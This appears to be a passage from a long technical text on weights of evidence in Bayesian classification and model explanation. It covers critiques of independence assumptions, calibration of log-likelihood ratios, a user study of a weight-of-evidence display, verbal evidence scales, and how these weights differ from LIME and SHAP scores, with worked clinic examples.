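Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, refuted the claim with an example of three equally probable hypotheses. One piece of evidence occurs half the time under each hypothesis, so it is irrelevant. A second piece always occurs under the first hypothesis and never under the other two. All the assumptions hold, yet the second piece of evidence proves the first hypothesis. Glymour traced the mistake to an algebraic error in an older theorem that Pednault and colleagues had relied on, but left open whether their claim would hold if no hypothesis could be ruled out.

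Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, showed that it would still be false, but also proved a result that is nearly as damaging. Under the same assumptions, at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis. For two pieces of evidence E and F and n hypotheses, one writes out the assumptions for each hypothesis and adds up the n equations. After simplification, this gives

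(n − 2) × P(E and F) = (n − 2) × P(E) × P(F)

With two hypotheses, both sides are zero and nothing follows. With three or more, one can divide by n − 2, so E and F must be independent across all cases. Substituting this back into the equation for a single hypothesis H gives

[P(E) − P(E | H)] × [P(F) − P(F | H)] = 0

One of the two factors must be zero, so either E or F has no effect on the probability of H.

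In the example with classes A, B and C, each feature is present in half of all cases. If the features were independent across all cases, both would be present in 25 per cent of them, but both are present in 36 per cent. The scheme's assumptions therefore cannot all be true.

Johnson thought independence given a hypothesis was quite common in practice, at least approximately, but he found independence given its negation much less plausible. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity with unrelated errors. Their readings are independent if the true value is 20, but if we know only that it is not 20, a high reading on one makes a high reading on the other very likely.

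The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed the dispute in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft textbook chapter. He thought people accept the second assumption because they confuse two kinds of independence. Two facts may have no physical influence on each other, yet learning one may still change what we should expect of the other.

In Jaynes's example, a box of machine parts may be one-third defective (hypothesis A, with a prior probability of about 1/11), one-sixth defective (hypothesis B, about 10/11), or 99 per cent defective because the machine has gone badly wrong (hypothesis C, one in a million). At first, each defective part adds 3 decibans to the log-odds of A, because B is the only serious alternative. After seven defective parts in a row, the log-odds of A are about +10 decibans. By then C is plausible enough that further defective parts become evidence against A, eventually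 lowering its log-odds by about 4.7 decibans each.

The error does not always change the decision. In the late 1980s, Heckerman compared two versions of Pathfinder, which covered 51 diseases. One assumed that features were independent given each disease. The other multiplied likelihood ratios for each disease against all the rest, as PROSPECTOR did, and then rescaled the resulting probabilities because they did not add up to one. Both used the same estimates from one expert pathologist.

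Over 24 usable cases, the pathologist rated the first version's probabilities at 8.52 out of 10 on average and the second's at 7.33. But when Heckerman measured how much harm the resulting diagnoses would do to patients, the two versions scored the same. Each gave the best diagnosis in 17 of the 24 cases.

The second version usually gave flatter probabilities. To explain why, Heckerman imagined three equally common diseases and many findings, each with a probability of 0.8 under the first disease, 0.6 under the second and 0.2 under the third. Each finding favours the first disease over the rest by a ratio of 0.8/0.4, but it also favours the second over the rest by 0.6/0.5. As findings accumulate, the second version's probabilities for both diseases approach one, and rescaling makes each a half, although the correct probability of the first disease approaches one.

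In five cases the pathologist preferred the flatter probabilities. Heckerman attributed this to both versions counting overlapping features too heavily, which the flattening partly offset. This is a poor defence of the method, because the individual weights can still be misleading when two errors cancel in the prediction.

### When a log-ratio is a weight of evidence

Two density models will always produce a log-ratio, however badly they fit the data. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, explain when such a number can be interpreted as a weight of evidence. They start from Good's observation that a weight contains everything the evidence reveals about two hypotheses. Someone who learns only the weight should therefore change the odds by as much as someone who sees the evidence itself.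 A computed log-ratio L is calibrated if

log [P(L | H) / P(L | H′)] = L

To check this, one can collect the cases whose computed total is about 2. The proportion of flu patients with this total should be e², or about 7.4, times the proportion of other patients with it.

The example with fever recorded twice fails the check. The computed total is +2.77 for 80 per cent of flu patients and 20 per cent of the others, but the ratio of those proportions is 4, and its logarithm is 1.39.

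A second check uses Turing's result that the variance of normally distributed weights is twice their mean. Noé and colleagues report that researchers have used this check for systems that verify a speaker's voice. Under the other hypothesis, the mean must have the opposite sign and the variance must be the same. In the clinic, the weight of a single temperature reading has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 among flu patients, as required. If the same reading is entered and counted twice, the mean becomes 1 and the variance 4, double what it should be.

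Passing the check does not guarantee that each weight is right. In the three-class example, the weights of the two features for A against the rest sum to zero whether the features are present or absent. A total of zero is equally common inside and outside A, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it does not reflect the drop in A's probability when both features are present.

The choice of classes for the check also matters. A doctor who wants evidence about a patient needs weights calibrated against real diagnoses, while a developer who wants to understand a classifier needs weights that match its outputs. Noé and colleagues cite evidence that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. A faithful explanation of such a network will contain weights that are too large as evidence about the patient, and correcting them would hide the network's overconfidence.

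For more than two classes, Noé and colleagues combine log-ratios into a vector with one fewer entry than there are classes. Adding the evidence vector to the prior vector gives the posterior vector, so Bayes' rule is additive again. They use this to build a classifier whose outputs are designed to be calibrated likelihoods.

But the entries of the vector can be hard to interpret. With classes A, B and C, one possible entry compares A with the geometric mean of the other two. Apart from a scaling factor, each feature then contributes log(0.5/0.3), or +0.51, in favour of A. These contributions add up correctly, even though the two features together make A less probable. Weights between pairs of classes are probably clearer to someone reading an explanation.

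A calibrated total can also be uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which is about finding parts of an image that are unlike the training data, points out that a predicted probability of 0.5 may mean that two classes overlap or that the model has seen too few similar cases. Keynes's concept of weight was meant to resolve a similar ambiguity. An ordinary classifier can also become very confident far from the training data. In the clinic, the formula for temperature gives a reading of 43 °C a weight of +5, even if no patient in either class has ever had that temperature. The paper proposes a classifier that outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, which becomes wider where data are scarce.

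When a weight is computed from counts, standard statistical methods give an approximate range for it. If 80 of 100 flu patients and 180 of 900 other patients have a fever, the weight of fever is 1.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 to 1.5. With a tenth as many patients in each group and the same proportions, the interval widens to about 0.9 to 1.9.

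## How the weights are displayed, and what ten practitioners made of them (2020–2021)

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues built a display for reading the computed weights and asked ten machine learning practitioners to use it. The display and its tutorial ran in Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine text, code and charts.

### The display

The tool draws one horizontal bar for each feature and sorts the bars by weight. Blue bars show evidence for the predicted class and red bars show evidence against it, with the shade indicating its strength. A heading names the two hypotheses being compared. A panel below the bars adds the prior log-odds to the total weight to give the posterior log-odds.

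In the study, the tool explained the predictions of the random forest that sorted news articles. For one article, the forest predicted "world" with a probability of 0.99. The prior log-odds were −1.09, because about a quarter of the articles were world news. Adding the total weight of 5.69 gave posterior log-odds of 4.60.

Another chart shows the prior log-odds of all six classes. Only 2,099 of the 33,510 articles in the notebook came from the lifestyle section, so its prior log-odds were about −2.71. An article therefore needs a total weight above 2.71 before "lifestyle" becomes more probable than the other five classes together. The tutorial warns that all the prior log-odds may be negative, which can look like a mistake to someone used to two classes. With six classes, every prior can easily be below one half.

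Users could choose between bars for single features and bars for groups of features, such as all those that measure an article's length. They could also choose between a single explanation and a sequential one. To switch, they had to edit a line of code and run it again.

A bar shows how much a feature's value counts, but not whether the value is high or low. The notebook therefore included a chart that showed where the article's values fell among those of the training articles. Unlike the nomograms of 2004, the bars also do not show what weight a different value would have had.

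### Words for weights

The tool also labels weights of up to 1.15 "not worth mentioning", up to 2.3 "substantial", up to 4.61 "strong" and anything larger "decisive". It uses the same labels for negative weights, which are evidence against the hypothesis.

These limits are the natural logarithms of about 3.2, 10 and 100. They match a scale for Bayes factors that Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, adapted from Harold Jeffreys. Jeffreys had graded evidence in steps of half a base-10 logarithmic unit, or 5 decibans. Kass and Raftery merged two of his grades, so "strong" covers Bayes factors from 10 to 100.

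They argued that the categories roughly describe the standards of evidence in scientific research and are not a calibration, because betting already gives probability a meaningful scale. Other fields may need other standards, they added, citing Evett's argument that forensic evidence alone should have to produce odds of at least 1,000 to be conclusive in a criminal trial. They also offered a second scale, in which strong evidence starts at a ratio of 20.

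Later authors also changed the wording, replacing "substantial" with "moderate" because the original sounded too decisive, according to Statlect's *Jeffreys scale*. Forensic scientists use much more cautious scales. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reproduce one and call the match between words and numbers in such scales arbitrary. The next table applies four scales to the same evidence.

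| Likelihood ratio | Weight | 2021 tool | Kass and Raftery's second scale | Jeffreys's scale with new labels | Forensic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | Substantial | Positive | Moderate | Weak |
| 15 | 2.71 | Strong | Positive | Strong | Moderate |
| 50 | 3.91 | Strong | Strong | Very strong | Moderate |
| 200 | 5.30 | Decisive | Very strong | Extreme | Moderately strong |

The fever in the clinic, with its ratio of 4, is "substantial" evidence of flu on the tool's scale and "weak" evidence on the forensic scale. Neither label is wrong, since the ratio does not determine which word to use. But a doctor who sees only the word could draw quite different conclusions depending on the scale.

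"Decisive" is the label most likely to mislead, because whether evidence settles a question depends on the prior. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a weight of 4.61 raises its probability only to about 1 per cent. The labels also depend on how the developer divides the evidence. Two features with weights of 1.1 are each "not worth mentioning", but if the tool groups them, their combined weight of 2.2 is "substantial".

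The tutorial makes the numbers harder to interpret by giving log 2 as about 0.30. That is the base-10 logarithm, while the scale of words uses natural logarithms, in which log 2 is about 0.69. A reader who applied base 10 to a weight of 2.3 would read it as a ratio of about 200 instead of about 10.

### Hiding small weights

The tool can hide weights below a threshold of 2, for which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite Good's 1985 survey. The survey does not appear to contain such a rule. Good writes there that whether a weight is large enough depends on the prior and on what is at stake.

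The number may have come from Kass and Raftery's second scale, though this is only a guess. That scale uses twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, and values from 0 to 2 are "not worth more than a bare mention". A value of 2 corresponds to a weight of 1, close to the tool's own limit of 1.15.

A threshold of 2 conflicts with the verbal scale, because it would hide a feature with a weight of 1.9, which counts as "substantial" evidence. Five such features would together multiply the odds by more than 13,000, and the user would see none of them. A single bar for the sum of the hidden weights would show their combined effect, although it could still hide weights that offset each other.

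### Do people think in log-odds?

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite two older studies for the claim that people find log-odds natural. Peirce and Jastrow (1885) studied confidence in judging small differences in sensation, and Phillips and Edwards (1966) studied answering in log-odds. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also cite Gold and Shadlen (2001, 2002), who proposed ways the brain might encode log-odds when it makes decisions about what the senses detect, and named one of their papers after Banburismus. Zhang and Maloney (2012) reviewed studies of log-odds in perception, action and thought.

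This research gives some reason to expect that equal steps on a log-odds scale will feel like equal steps in confidence. The result about people answering in log-odds is the most relevant to a display because it concerns a scale they used deliberately.

But making a judgement is different from reading a chart. Good's comparison of the deciban with the decibel suggests a limit to the argument. Our hearing is roughly logarithmic, but few people know how loud 70 decibels is until someone gives them an example. Likewise, even if the brain adds up log-odds when judging moving dots, that may not help people understand a bar labelled 2.3.

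To read the display correctly, a user has to know which hypothesis the blue bars favour, add the bars, include the prior and convert the result into a probability. The conversion is hard because the effect of a weight depends on the starting probability. A weight of 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but one of 0.01 only to about 0.03. People may also distort probabilities even if they represent them as log-odds, and the title of Zhang and Maloney's review mentions distortion.

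Good expected that juries, doctors and most educated people would eventually express their judgements as Bayes factors and weights of evidence. But he wrote only that "some people, after some training" might find adding log-odds easier than multiplying odds. To help them, he noted that factors of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 correspond to about 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans. The interviews were a first step towards the user tests that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend.

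### The interviews

The researchers recruited practitioners by email and chose ten at random from the 41 who completed a survey. The ten had between 1 and 20 years of experience in machine learning. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated the role of machine learning in their jobs at 6.7 on average, but their experience with tools for explaining models at 3.2.

| Concept | Average familiarity, from 0 to 7 |
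|---|---|
| Log likelihoods | 3.3 |
| Log-odds ratios | 3.2 |
| Posterior class probabilities | 2.7 |
| Weight of evidence | 0.9 |

So log-odds were only moderately familiar even to people who worked with machine learning every day.

Each participant first spent about 40 minutes on a tutorial with invented medical examples and questions to check understanding. They then answered questions about the news classifier while thinking aloud. The paper describes a dataset of 39,797 articles with 59 features, but the notebook that participants used lists 33,510 articles and 53 features. The forest classified about 83 per cent of the test articles correctly. Sessions lasted 1.7 hours on average. The researchers marked the answers against a key two of them wrote beforehand.

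In the first part, participants named the characteristics of an article that had most affected the prediction. They also explained why the model was unsure about another article and suggested changes to that article that would make the model more confident. In the second part, they had to explain why the model had ruled out particular groups of classes, which they could do precisely only with a sequential explanation.

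### What the practitioners understood

Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial. On average, participants spent a third of their tutorial time on this section, and most then ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. This is another case of base-rate neglect, even though the participants could see the prior and had just read an explanation of it.

Yet participants gave correct answers in the main study even where the priors were relevant. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the priors indirectly, for example through the class probabilities on the screen. This seems plausible, since someone who sees that the model gives "world" a probability of 0.99 doesn't need to calculate it from the prior and the weights. The correct answers are therefore weak evidence that the panel with the prior worked as intended.

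Some participants confused negative weights with negative feature values, and two gave wrong answers as a result. The news data probably made this mistake easier because its features include an article's polarity, which measures whether its language is positive or negative. Negative polarity can count in favour of "world", in which case the feature has a negative value but a positive weight. A label such as "negative tone: favours world" would distinguish the value from the weight.

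Seven of the ten answered the second part accurately using the sequential explanations. One participant called them a "story of how the prediction was made", and another noticed a difference between two classes that they said they would otherwise have missed. Some of the more experienced practitioners distrusted the steps because the tool had chosen the groups of classes automatically. They also distrusted the feature groups, although the researchers had made those by hand.

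Participants had no clear preference between single features and groups, and all of them switched between the two. Those with more experience in machine learning tended to rely on single features, while those who dealt with customers tended to use groups. Participants most often asked for an interactive display that would let them switch without rerunning code.

Some practitioners did not expect to use the tool at work. Experienced practitioners already had ways to check a model's predictions, but thought the charts could help them explain predictions to other people. One practitioner who worked with medical data called the tool a "must-have" for working with customers.

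### What ten interviews can show

Interviews like these are a good way to find common misunderstandings. If a fifth of practitioners would misread negative weights, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten chosen at random will do so. For a mistake that only one in 20 would make, the chance is 40 per cent. Because participants thought aloud, the researchers could also see why an answer was wrong.

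Ten people are too few to estimate how common a misunderstanding is. If seven of ten succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore did no statistical analysis, and they list the small sample and the restriction to practitioners among the study's limitations. Doctors or bank customers might have more trouble with log-odds, or they might know the subject well enough to notice mistakes that the practitioners missed.

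The study also had no comparison group answering the same questions with a different kind of explanation, so the results cannot show that weights of evidence are easier to understand than other scores. The second part was designed to suit sequential explanations, so success there shows that most participants could use such explanations, but not that they are better for other purposes.

The study also did not test whether the weights were accurate. The notebook estimated them with Gaussian naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, but many of the features overlap, such as the rate of unique words and the rate of unique words after removing very common ones. A participant could therefore read a bar correctly and still draw a false conclusion about the forest.

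Participants who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give more accurate answers. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that any such tool should include a good tutorial. This is sensible advice, but the pattern does not prove that the tutorial helped, because careful people may both spend longer on a tutorial and answer questions better.

### Later experiments with bars

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) reported a larger study of how people read bars in *CoAX*. They used LIME and SHAP scores rather than weights of evidence, with two classes and five features. Participants guessed the model's prediction. Some saw signed bars, which pointed for or against a class, and others saw unsigned bars, which showed only how important each feature was.

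Twenty undergraduates first thought aloud as they worked. With signed bars, all of them used roughly the same strategy of adding up the evidence for each side. They looked mainly at the longest bars and considered the shorter ones when the two sides were close. With unsigned bars, their strategies varied. Some treated the importance scores as a pattern to memorize and ignored the features' values.

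Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online. People shown signed bars predicted the model's answers better than people shown no explanation, and slightly better than people shown unsigned bars. The researchers had excluded another 165 people, a third of those who took a simple comprehension test, because they failed it. The results therefore apply to people who had understood the basic instructions.

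These findings support the use of bars for and against a hypothesis, but they also point to a risk for weights of evidence. Someone who adds up only the feature bars for the clinic's patient with a fever and no cough will neglect the base rate and wrongly predict flu. If the tool also drew the prior as a bar, adding up all the bars would give the right answer, and this would be easy to test.

A reader may also be able to add the bars without understanding the model. In *XALIGN* (2026), a study of another visual tool, participants found the panel of feature scores fairly easy to read, but all said it was harder to understand why the model had made a particular prediction, partly because features interact. The experts among them suggested adding a short summary in plain language.

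### Numbers or words

Research on juries offers the most evidence about whether such a summary should use words or numbers. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which lay people received numerical likelihood ratios, and in some of the studies other participants received statements such as "strong support". A researcher can measure understanding by calculating the likelihood ratio that a person in effect applied, as in the survey of primary care practitioners, and comparing it with the one the expert gave.

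The review concludes that research does not show which format is best. None of the studies tested a likelihood ratio in words, such as "the findings are much more probable if the two samples have the same source". Morrison and colleagues also quote an earlier review by Eldridge, which found that jurors do not understand numerical testimony well, though they may prefer it. Jurors varied widely in how they interpreted verbal expressions, but tended to rank them in about the right order. This suggests that words can show which of two features matters more, but are a poor way to show by how much. Displaying both words and numbers, as the 2021 tool does, seems a reasonable compromise.

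Explaining the numbers may not help much. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed participants videos of expert testimony, with or without an explanation of what a likelihood ratio means. With the explanation, slightly more people changed their odds by the amount the expert had stated, but it did not reduce the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to mistake the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent for the probability that the accused is innocent. Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the explanation improved understanding. A 40-minute tutorial with exercises may well work better than a witness's explanation, but the ten interviews cannot show whether it does, because every interviewee took the tutorial.

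## How weights of evidence differ from LIME and SHAP scores

LIME, SHAP and weight of evidence all give each feature a number with a sign, so a bar for fever looks much the same in a LIME or SHAP chart as in the weight-of-evidence display that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues built. But the numbers can differ in size and even in sign, because the methods start from different reference points. LIME and SHAP divide up the model's output, usually the posterior probability of a class, while weight of evidence starts from how probable the features are within each class. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues compare this difference to the one between discriminative and generative models.

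### Averaging over subsets of features

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) addresses a problem with removing one feature at a time. If two features are each enough for the prediction, neither gets any credit. The paper's example is the expression "1 OR 1", whose value is 1.

Their solution is to start with both inputs hidden and reveal them one by one. If each hidden input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected value of the expression is 3/4. Revealing either input raises it to 1, so whichever comes first gets a contribution of 1/4 and the other gets zero. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each input 1/8. The contributions add up to 1/4, the difference between the actual value and the expected one.

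This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions:

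1. The contributions add up to the total.
2. Two features that have the same effect on every set get the same contribution.
3. A feature that never has any effect gets zero.
4. When two games are added together, so are the contributions.

Calculating the formula exactly takes too long with many features, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate it by sampling. They put the features in a random order, choose a random input and make two copies of it. In both copies, they replace the values of the features that come before i with the patient's values. In the first copy, they also replace the value of i. The model's output for the first copy minus its output for the second is one sample of i's contribution, and the average of many samples approaches the Shapley value. Even in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature keep 99 per cent of the estimates within 0.01 of the correct value. Most of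 their explanations took less than a minute, but one for a model with 279 features took more than an hour.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach. A complex model may be impossible to summarize as a whole, but a simple model may be able to imitate it for inputs similar to the one in question. Their method, LIME, has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as the words of a message or the patches of an image.
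2. Create many variations of the case by removing components at random.
3. Run the classifier on each variation and record the probability it gives to the class.
4. Make variations count less the further they are from the original. At distance D, a variation counts in proportion to exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the kernel width.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few components to the recorded probabilities. Its coefficients are the scores.

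Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a diagnosis of flu, in which sneezing and a headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against. A LIME score measures how much the output changes when a component changes, so these scores are not weights of evidence, although they look similar.

For the clinic's patient with a fever and no cough, LIME has only four combinations of fever and cough to try. A perfect model gives this patient a 0.13 probability of flu. The probability would be 0.47 with a cough as well, 0.01 with neither, and 0.05 with only a cough. If all four combinations count equally, the LIME scores are +0.27 for the fever and −0.19 for the missing cough. With a very narrow kernel, the combination least like the patient's, a cough without a fever, hardly counts, and the scores become +0.12 and −0.34. The kernel width therefore determines whether the fever or the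 missing cough appears more important. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the case, and they suggest showing users how well the linear model fits.

Fitting LIME to the log-odds solves this problem in the clinic, where the log-odds are exactly a sum of one term per sign. The scores are then +2.77 for the fever and −1.79 for the missing cough, whatever the kernel width. But each score, like a logistic regression coefficient, is the difference between a sign's two weights of evidence, not a weight itself. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that LIME, with enough samples and a logistic link, recovers the coefficients of a logistic regression, and they conclude that its explanations coincide with weights of evidence. That conclusion depends on their assumption that each term wx is a weight of evidence,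 which is false here.

LIME can still find serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME gave a high score to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. If the two classes were equally common, its weight of evidence would be about 4.6, so weights would probably have revealed the fault too.

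### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME, the earlier Shapley methods and several methods for neural networks all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one score per feature. They named three properties that such scores should have:

- **Local accuracy.** The constant and the scores add up to the model's output.
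- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three properties. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, and defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S.

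They also found a way to calculate Shapley values with LIME's regression. In this version, Kernel SHAP, a variation that keeps s of the n features counts in proportion to

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. With ten features, a variation that keeps one feature or nine counts 70 times as much as one that keeps five. LIME, by contrast, gives little importance to a variation that keeps only one feature, because it is far from the original.

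The proof that only Shapley values have these properties applies only after someone has chosen v, so it does not rule out weights of evidence. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several choices of v from the literature that give very different scores for the same prediction. Weight of evidence corresponds to another choice, in which v(S) is the posterior log-odds of the class given only the features in S. Then v starts at the prior log-odds, and adding a feature changes v by that feature's weight. In naive Bayes, the change is the same in every order, so the Shapley value is the weight of evidence. When features are dependent, the Shapley value is the average of the weights over all orders. For the patient with two thermometer readings, this average is about 0.64 for the ear reading and 0.14 for the forehead reading.

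### The exact difference for naive Bayes

SHAP uses a different value function v, which averages the model's outputs over the unknown features. If the output is the log-odds, SHAP therefore averages log-odds. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023) worked out the effect of this difference in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*.

In naive Bayes, the log-odds are the prior log-odds plus one weight Wᵢ(xᵢ) for each feature. When only the features in S are known, each of the others contributes its average weight over the population:

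v(S) = prior log-odds + sum over i in S of Wᵢ(xᵢ) + sum over i not in S of average(Wᵢ)

Adding a feature m to S replaces average(Wₘ) with Wₘ(xₘ) and leaves every other term unchanged. The difference does not depend on which features are already in S, so there is no need to go through all the orders. The Shapley value is

φₘ = Wₘ(xₘ) − average(Wₘ)

In other words, it is the feature's weight of evidence minus the average of that weight over all patients.

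A fever has a weight of +1.39, and the absence of a fever has a weight of −1.39. In the clinic, 26 per cent of patients have a fever, so the average weight is −0.67. The Shapley value of a fever is its weight minus this average, or +2.05. The average weight for cough is −0.31, so the absence of a cough has a Shapley value of −0.79.

| | Starting point | Fever | No cough | Final log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
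| Weight of evidence | −2.20, the prior | +1.39 | −1.10 | −1.91 |
| Shapley value of the log-odds | −3.17, the average log-odds | +2.05 | −0.79 | −1.91 |
| LIME fitted to the log-odds | −2.89, a patient with a cough and no fever | +2.77 | −1.79 | −1.91 |

All three explanations add up to the model's output, but they compare the patient with different reference points. Sarpong and Commey therefore insist on reporting the reference point.

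The average log-odds of −3.17 correspond to a probability of 0.04, although 10 per cent of the patients have flu. Someone who reads the starting point of this SHAP explanation as the base rate will therefore underestimate how common flu is among the patients. Each feature's Shapley values also average to zero over the population, while its weights of evidence do not. Most of the clinic's patients do not have flu, so their temperatures provide evidence against flu on average.

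### When the signs disagree

Suppose the clinic also uses a flu test whose result can be positive, unclear or negative. The next table gives the Shapley values of the log-odds for a clinic where 10% of patients have flu and for a clinic where 50% do.

| Result | Share of flu patients | Share of other patients | Weight of evidence | Shapley value, 10% flu | Shapley value, 50% flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
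| Positive | 60% | 10% | +1.79 | +2.40 | +1.75 |
| Unclear | 27% | 30% | −0.11 | +0.50 | −0.14 |
| Negative | 13% | 60% | −1.53 | −0.92 | −1.57 |

An unclear test result is slightly less common among flu patients than among others, so it is weak evidence against flu and lowers the probability from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent. Yet its Shapley value in the first clinic is +0.50. Most patients there test negative, so the test lowers the log-odds of flu by 0.61 on average, while an unclear result lowers them by only 0.11, which is 0.50 less.

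The weight measures how much the result should change the belief of a doctor who knew only the base rate, while the Shapley value measures how the patient's score compares with the scores of all the patients who took the test. A doctor may reasonably want to know either, but would be wrong to take the Shapley value of +0.50 as evidence of flu.

The Shapley value also depends on how common flu is. For an unclear result, it becomes negative once more than about 41 per cent of patients have flu, although the test works as before. The weight of evidence stays at −0.11. If an explanation is meant to keep the evidence separate from the base rate, this is a strong argument for the weight.

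The logistic regression on temperature has the same problem. At 37.8 °C, the weight of evidence was −0.2, but multiplying the coefficient by the difference from the clinic's mean temperature gave +0.2. The second number is the SHAP value, since Lundberg and Lee show that a linear model with independent features has SHAP values of w(x − mean), where w is the feature's coefficient.

The disagreement comes from averaging log-odds, and it may disappear if SHAP is applied to probabilities. With the test as the only feature, the average probability of flu after the test is 10 per cent, the same as before it. An unclear result gives 9.1 per cent, so its SHAP value is −0.009, which has the same sign as the weight. Comparisons between SHAP scores and weights of evidence therefore depend on whether the SHAP scores divide up log-odds or probabilities.

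### Which average?

Lemaire and colleagues define v as an average over the unknown features given the known ones, but their calculation uses each unknown feature's overall frequencies, whatever the known features are. Fever and cough are related in the clinic as a whole, so taking the known one into account would change the Shapley values from +2.05 and −0.79 to +2.18 and −0.92.

The formula is therefore exact for interventional Shapley values, which vary the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The other kind, conditional Shapley values, are much harder to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing them for data from a naive Bayes distribution is NP-hard, even for a very simple function, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time in every case.

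The simpler formula is much faster than Kernel SHAP. It took less than 10 seconds to explain the predictions for all 48,842 cases in one dataset, while Kernel SHAP took about 12 seconds to explain a single prediction for a dataset of 690 cases.

### Comparisons on real data

Lemaire and colleagues compared their Shapley values with weights of evidence on ten two-class datasets. For every case, they measured how similarly the two methods ranked the features, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. The average for each dataset was between 0.82 and 1.00.

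The two rankings agree well, but that is little evidence that the signs agree. If every feature had the same average weight, subtracting it would leave the ranking unchanged but could turn small negative weights into positive Shapley values. The classifier also made agreement more likely, because it multiplied each feature's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1, much as the Glasgow group's shrinkage factors did, and these factors affect both rankings in the same way. Lemaire and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for their result.

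They also compared their Shapley values with those from Kernel SHAP, which they applied to probabilities. This time they averaged the absolute values over many cases to get one score per feature. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.84 to 1.00, and Kendall's correlation from 0.71 to 1.00.

For more than two classes, they calculate a feature's Shapley value for each class against all the others and add up the absolute values. This shows which features matter most overall but loses the direction of their effects. For example, a feature gets a score of 2 whether it contributes +1.0, −0.5 and −0.5 to three classes or −1.0, +0.5 and +0.5. A doctor could not tell from this score whether a symptom points towards a disease or away from it.

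Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, treated the weights as the correct answer and reached a less favourable result. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 20 datasets, applied LIME and Kernel SHAP to the log-odds, and compared the resulting scores with the weights, ranking features by absolute size. The average rank correlation with the weights was 0.55 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP, and on one dataset the correlation for LIME was negative.

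They interpret these figures as the accuracy of each method, which is unfair to SHAP because even exact Shapley values differ from the weights by the population averages. Ranking by absolute size makes this difference matter more. For instance, the unclear test result would rank near the bottom by weight but could rank well above other features by Shapley value. The figures do show that replacing one kind of score with the other can change which features a user sees first.

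Rahnama and colleagues ran the same test with logistic regression, taking the coefficient times the feature value, wx, as the correct score. LIME's average correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.15 when they rescaled the features differently, which puzzled them because the models' predictions hardly changed. Part of the reason may be that wx depends on where a feature's zero point is, so rescaling also changed the scores they took as correct. The weights of a naive Bayes classifier don't depend on the zero point, and when those were taken as the correct scores, LIME's average correlation changed much less, from 0.55 to 0.64.

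### A feature the model does not use

A feature can also have a nonzero weight of evidence when it has no effect on the model's predictions. Suppose two switches, x₁ and x₂, are each on half the time and are in the same position 90 per cent of the time. A model uses only x₁ and predicts class 1 exactly when x₁ is on. If both switches are on and the explanation takes x₂ first, the weight of x₂ is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, because x₂ is on in 90 per cent of the inputs in class 1 and 10 per cent of the others. If the explanation takes x₁ first, x₁ determines the class and x₂ adds no further evidence.

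Interventional Shapley values give x₂ a score of zero because changing x₂ alone never changes the output. Conditional Shapley values give x₂ a nonzero score because learning that x₂ is on raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. Averaging over both orders of revealing the features gives x₁ a score of 0.3 and x₂ a score of 0.2.

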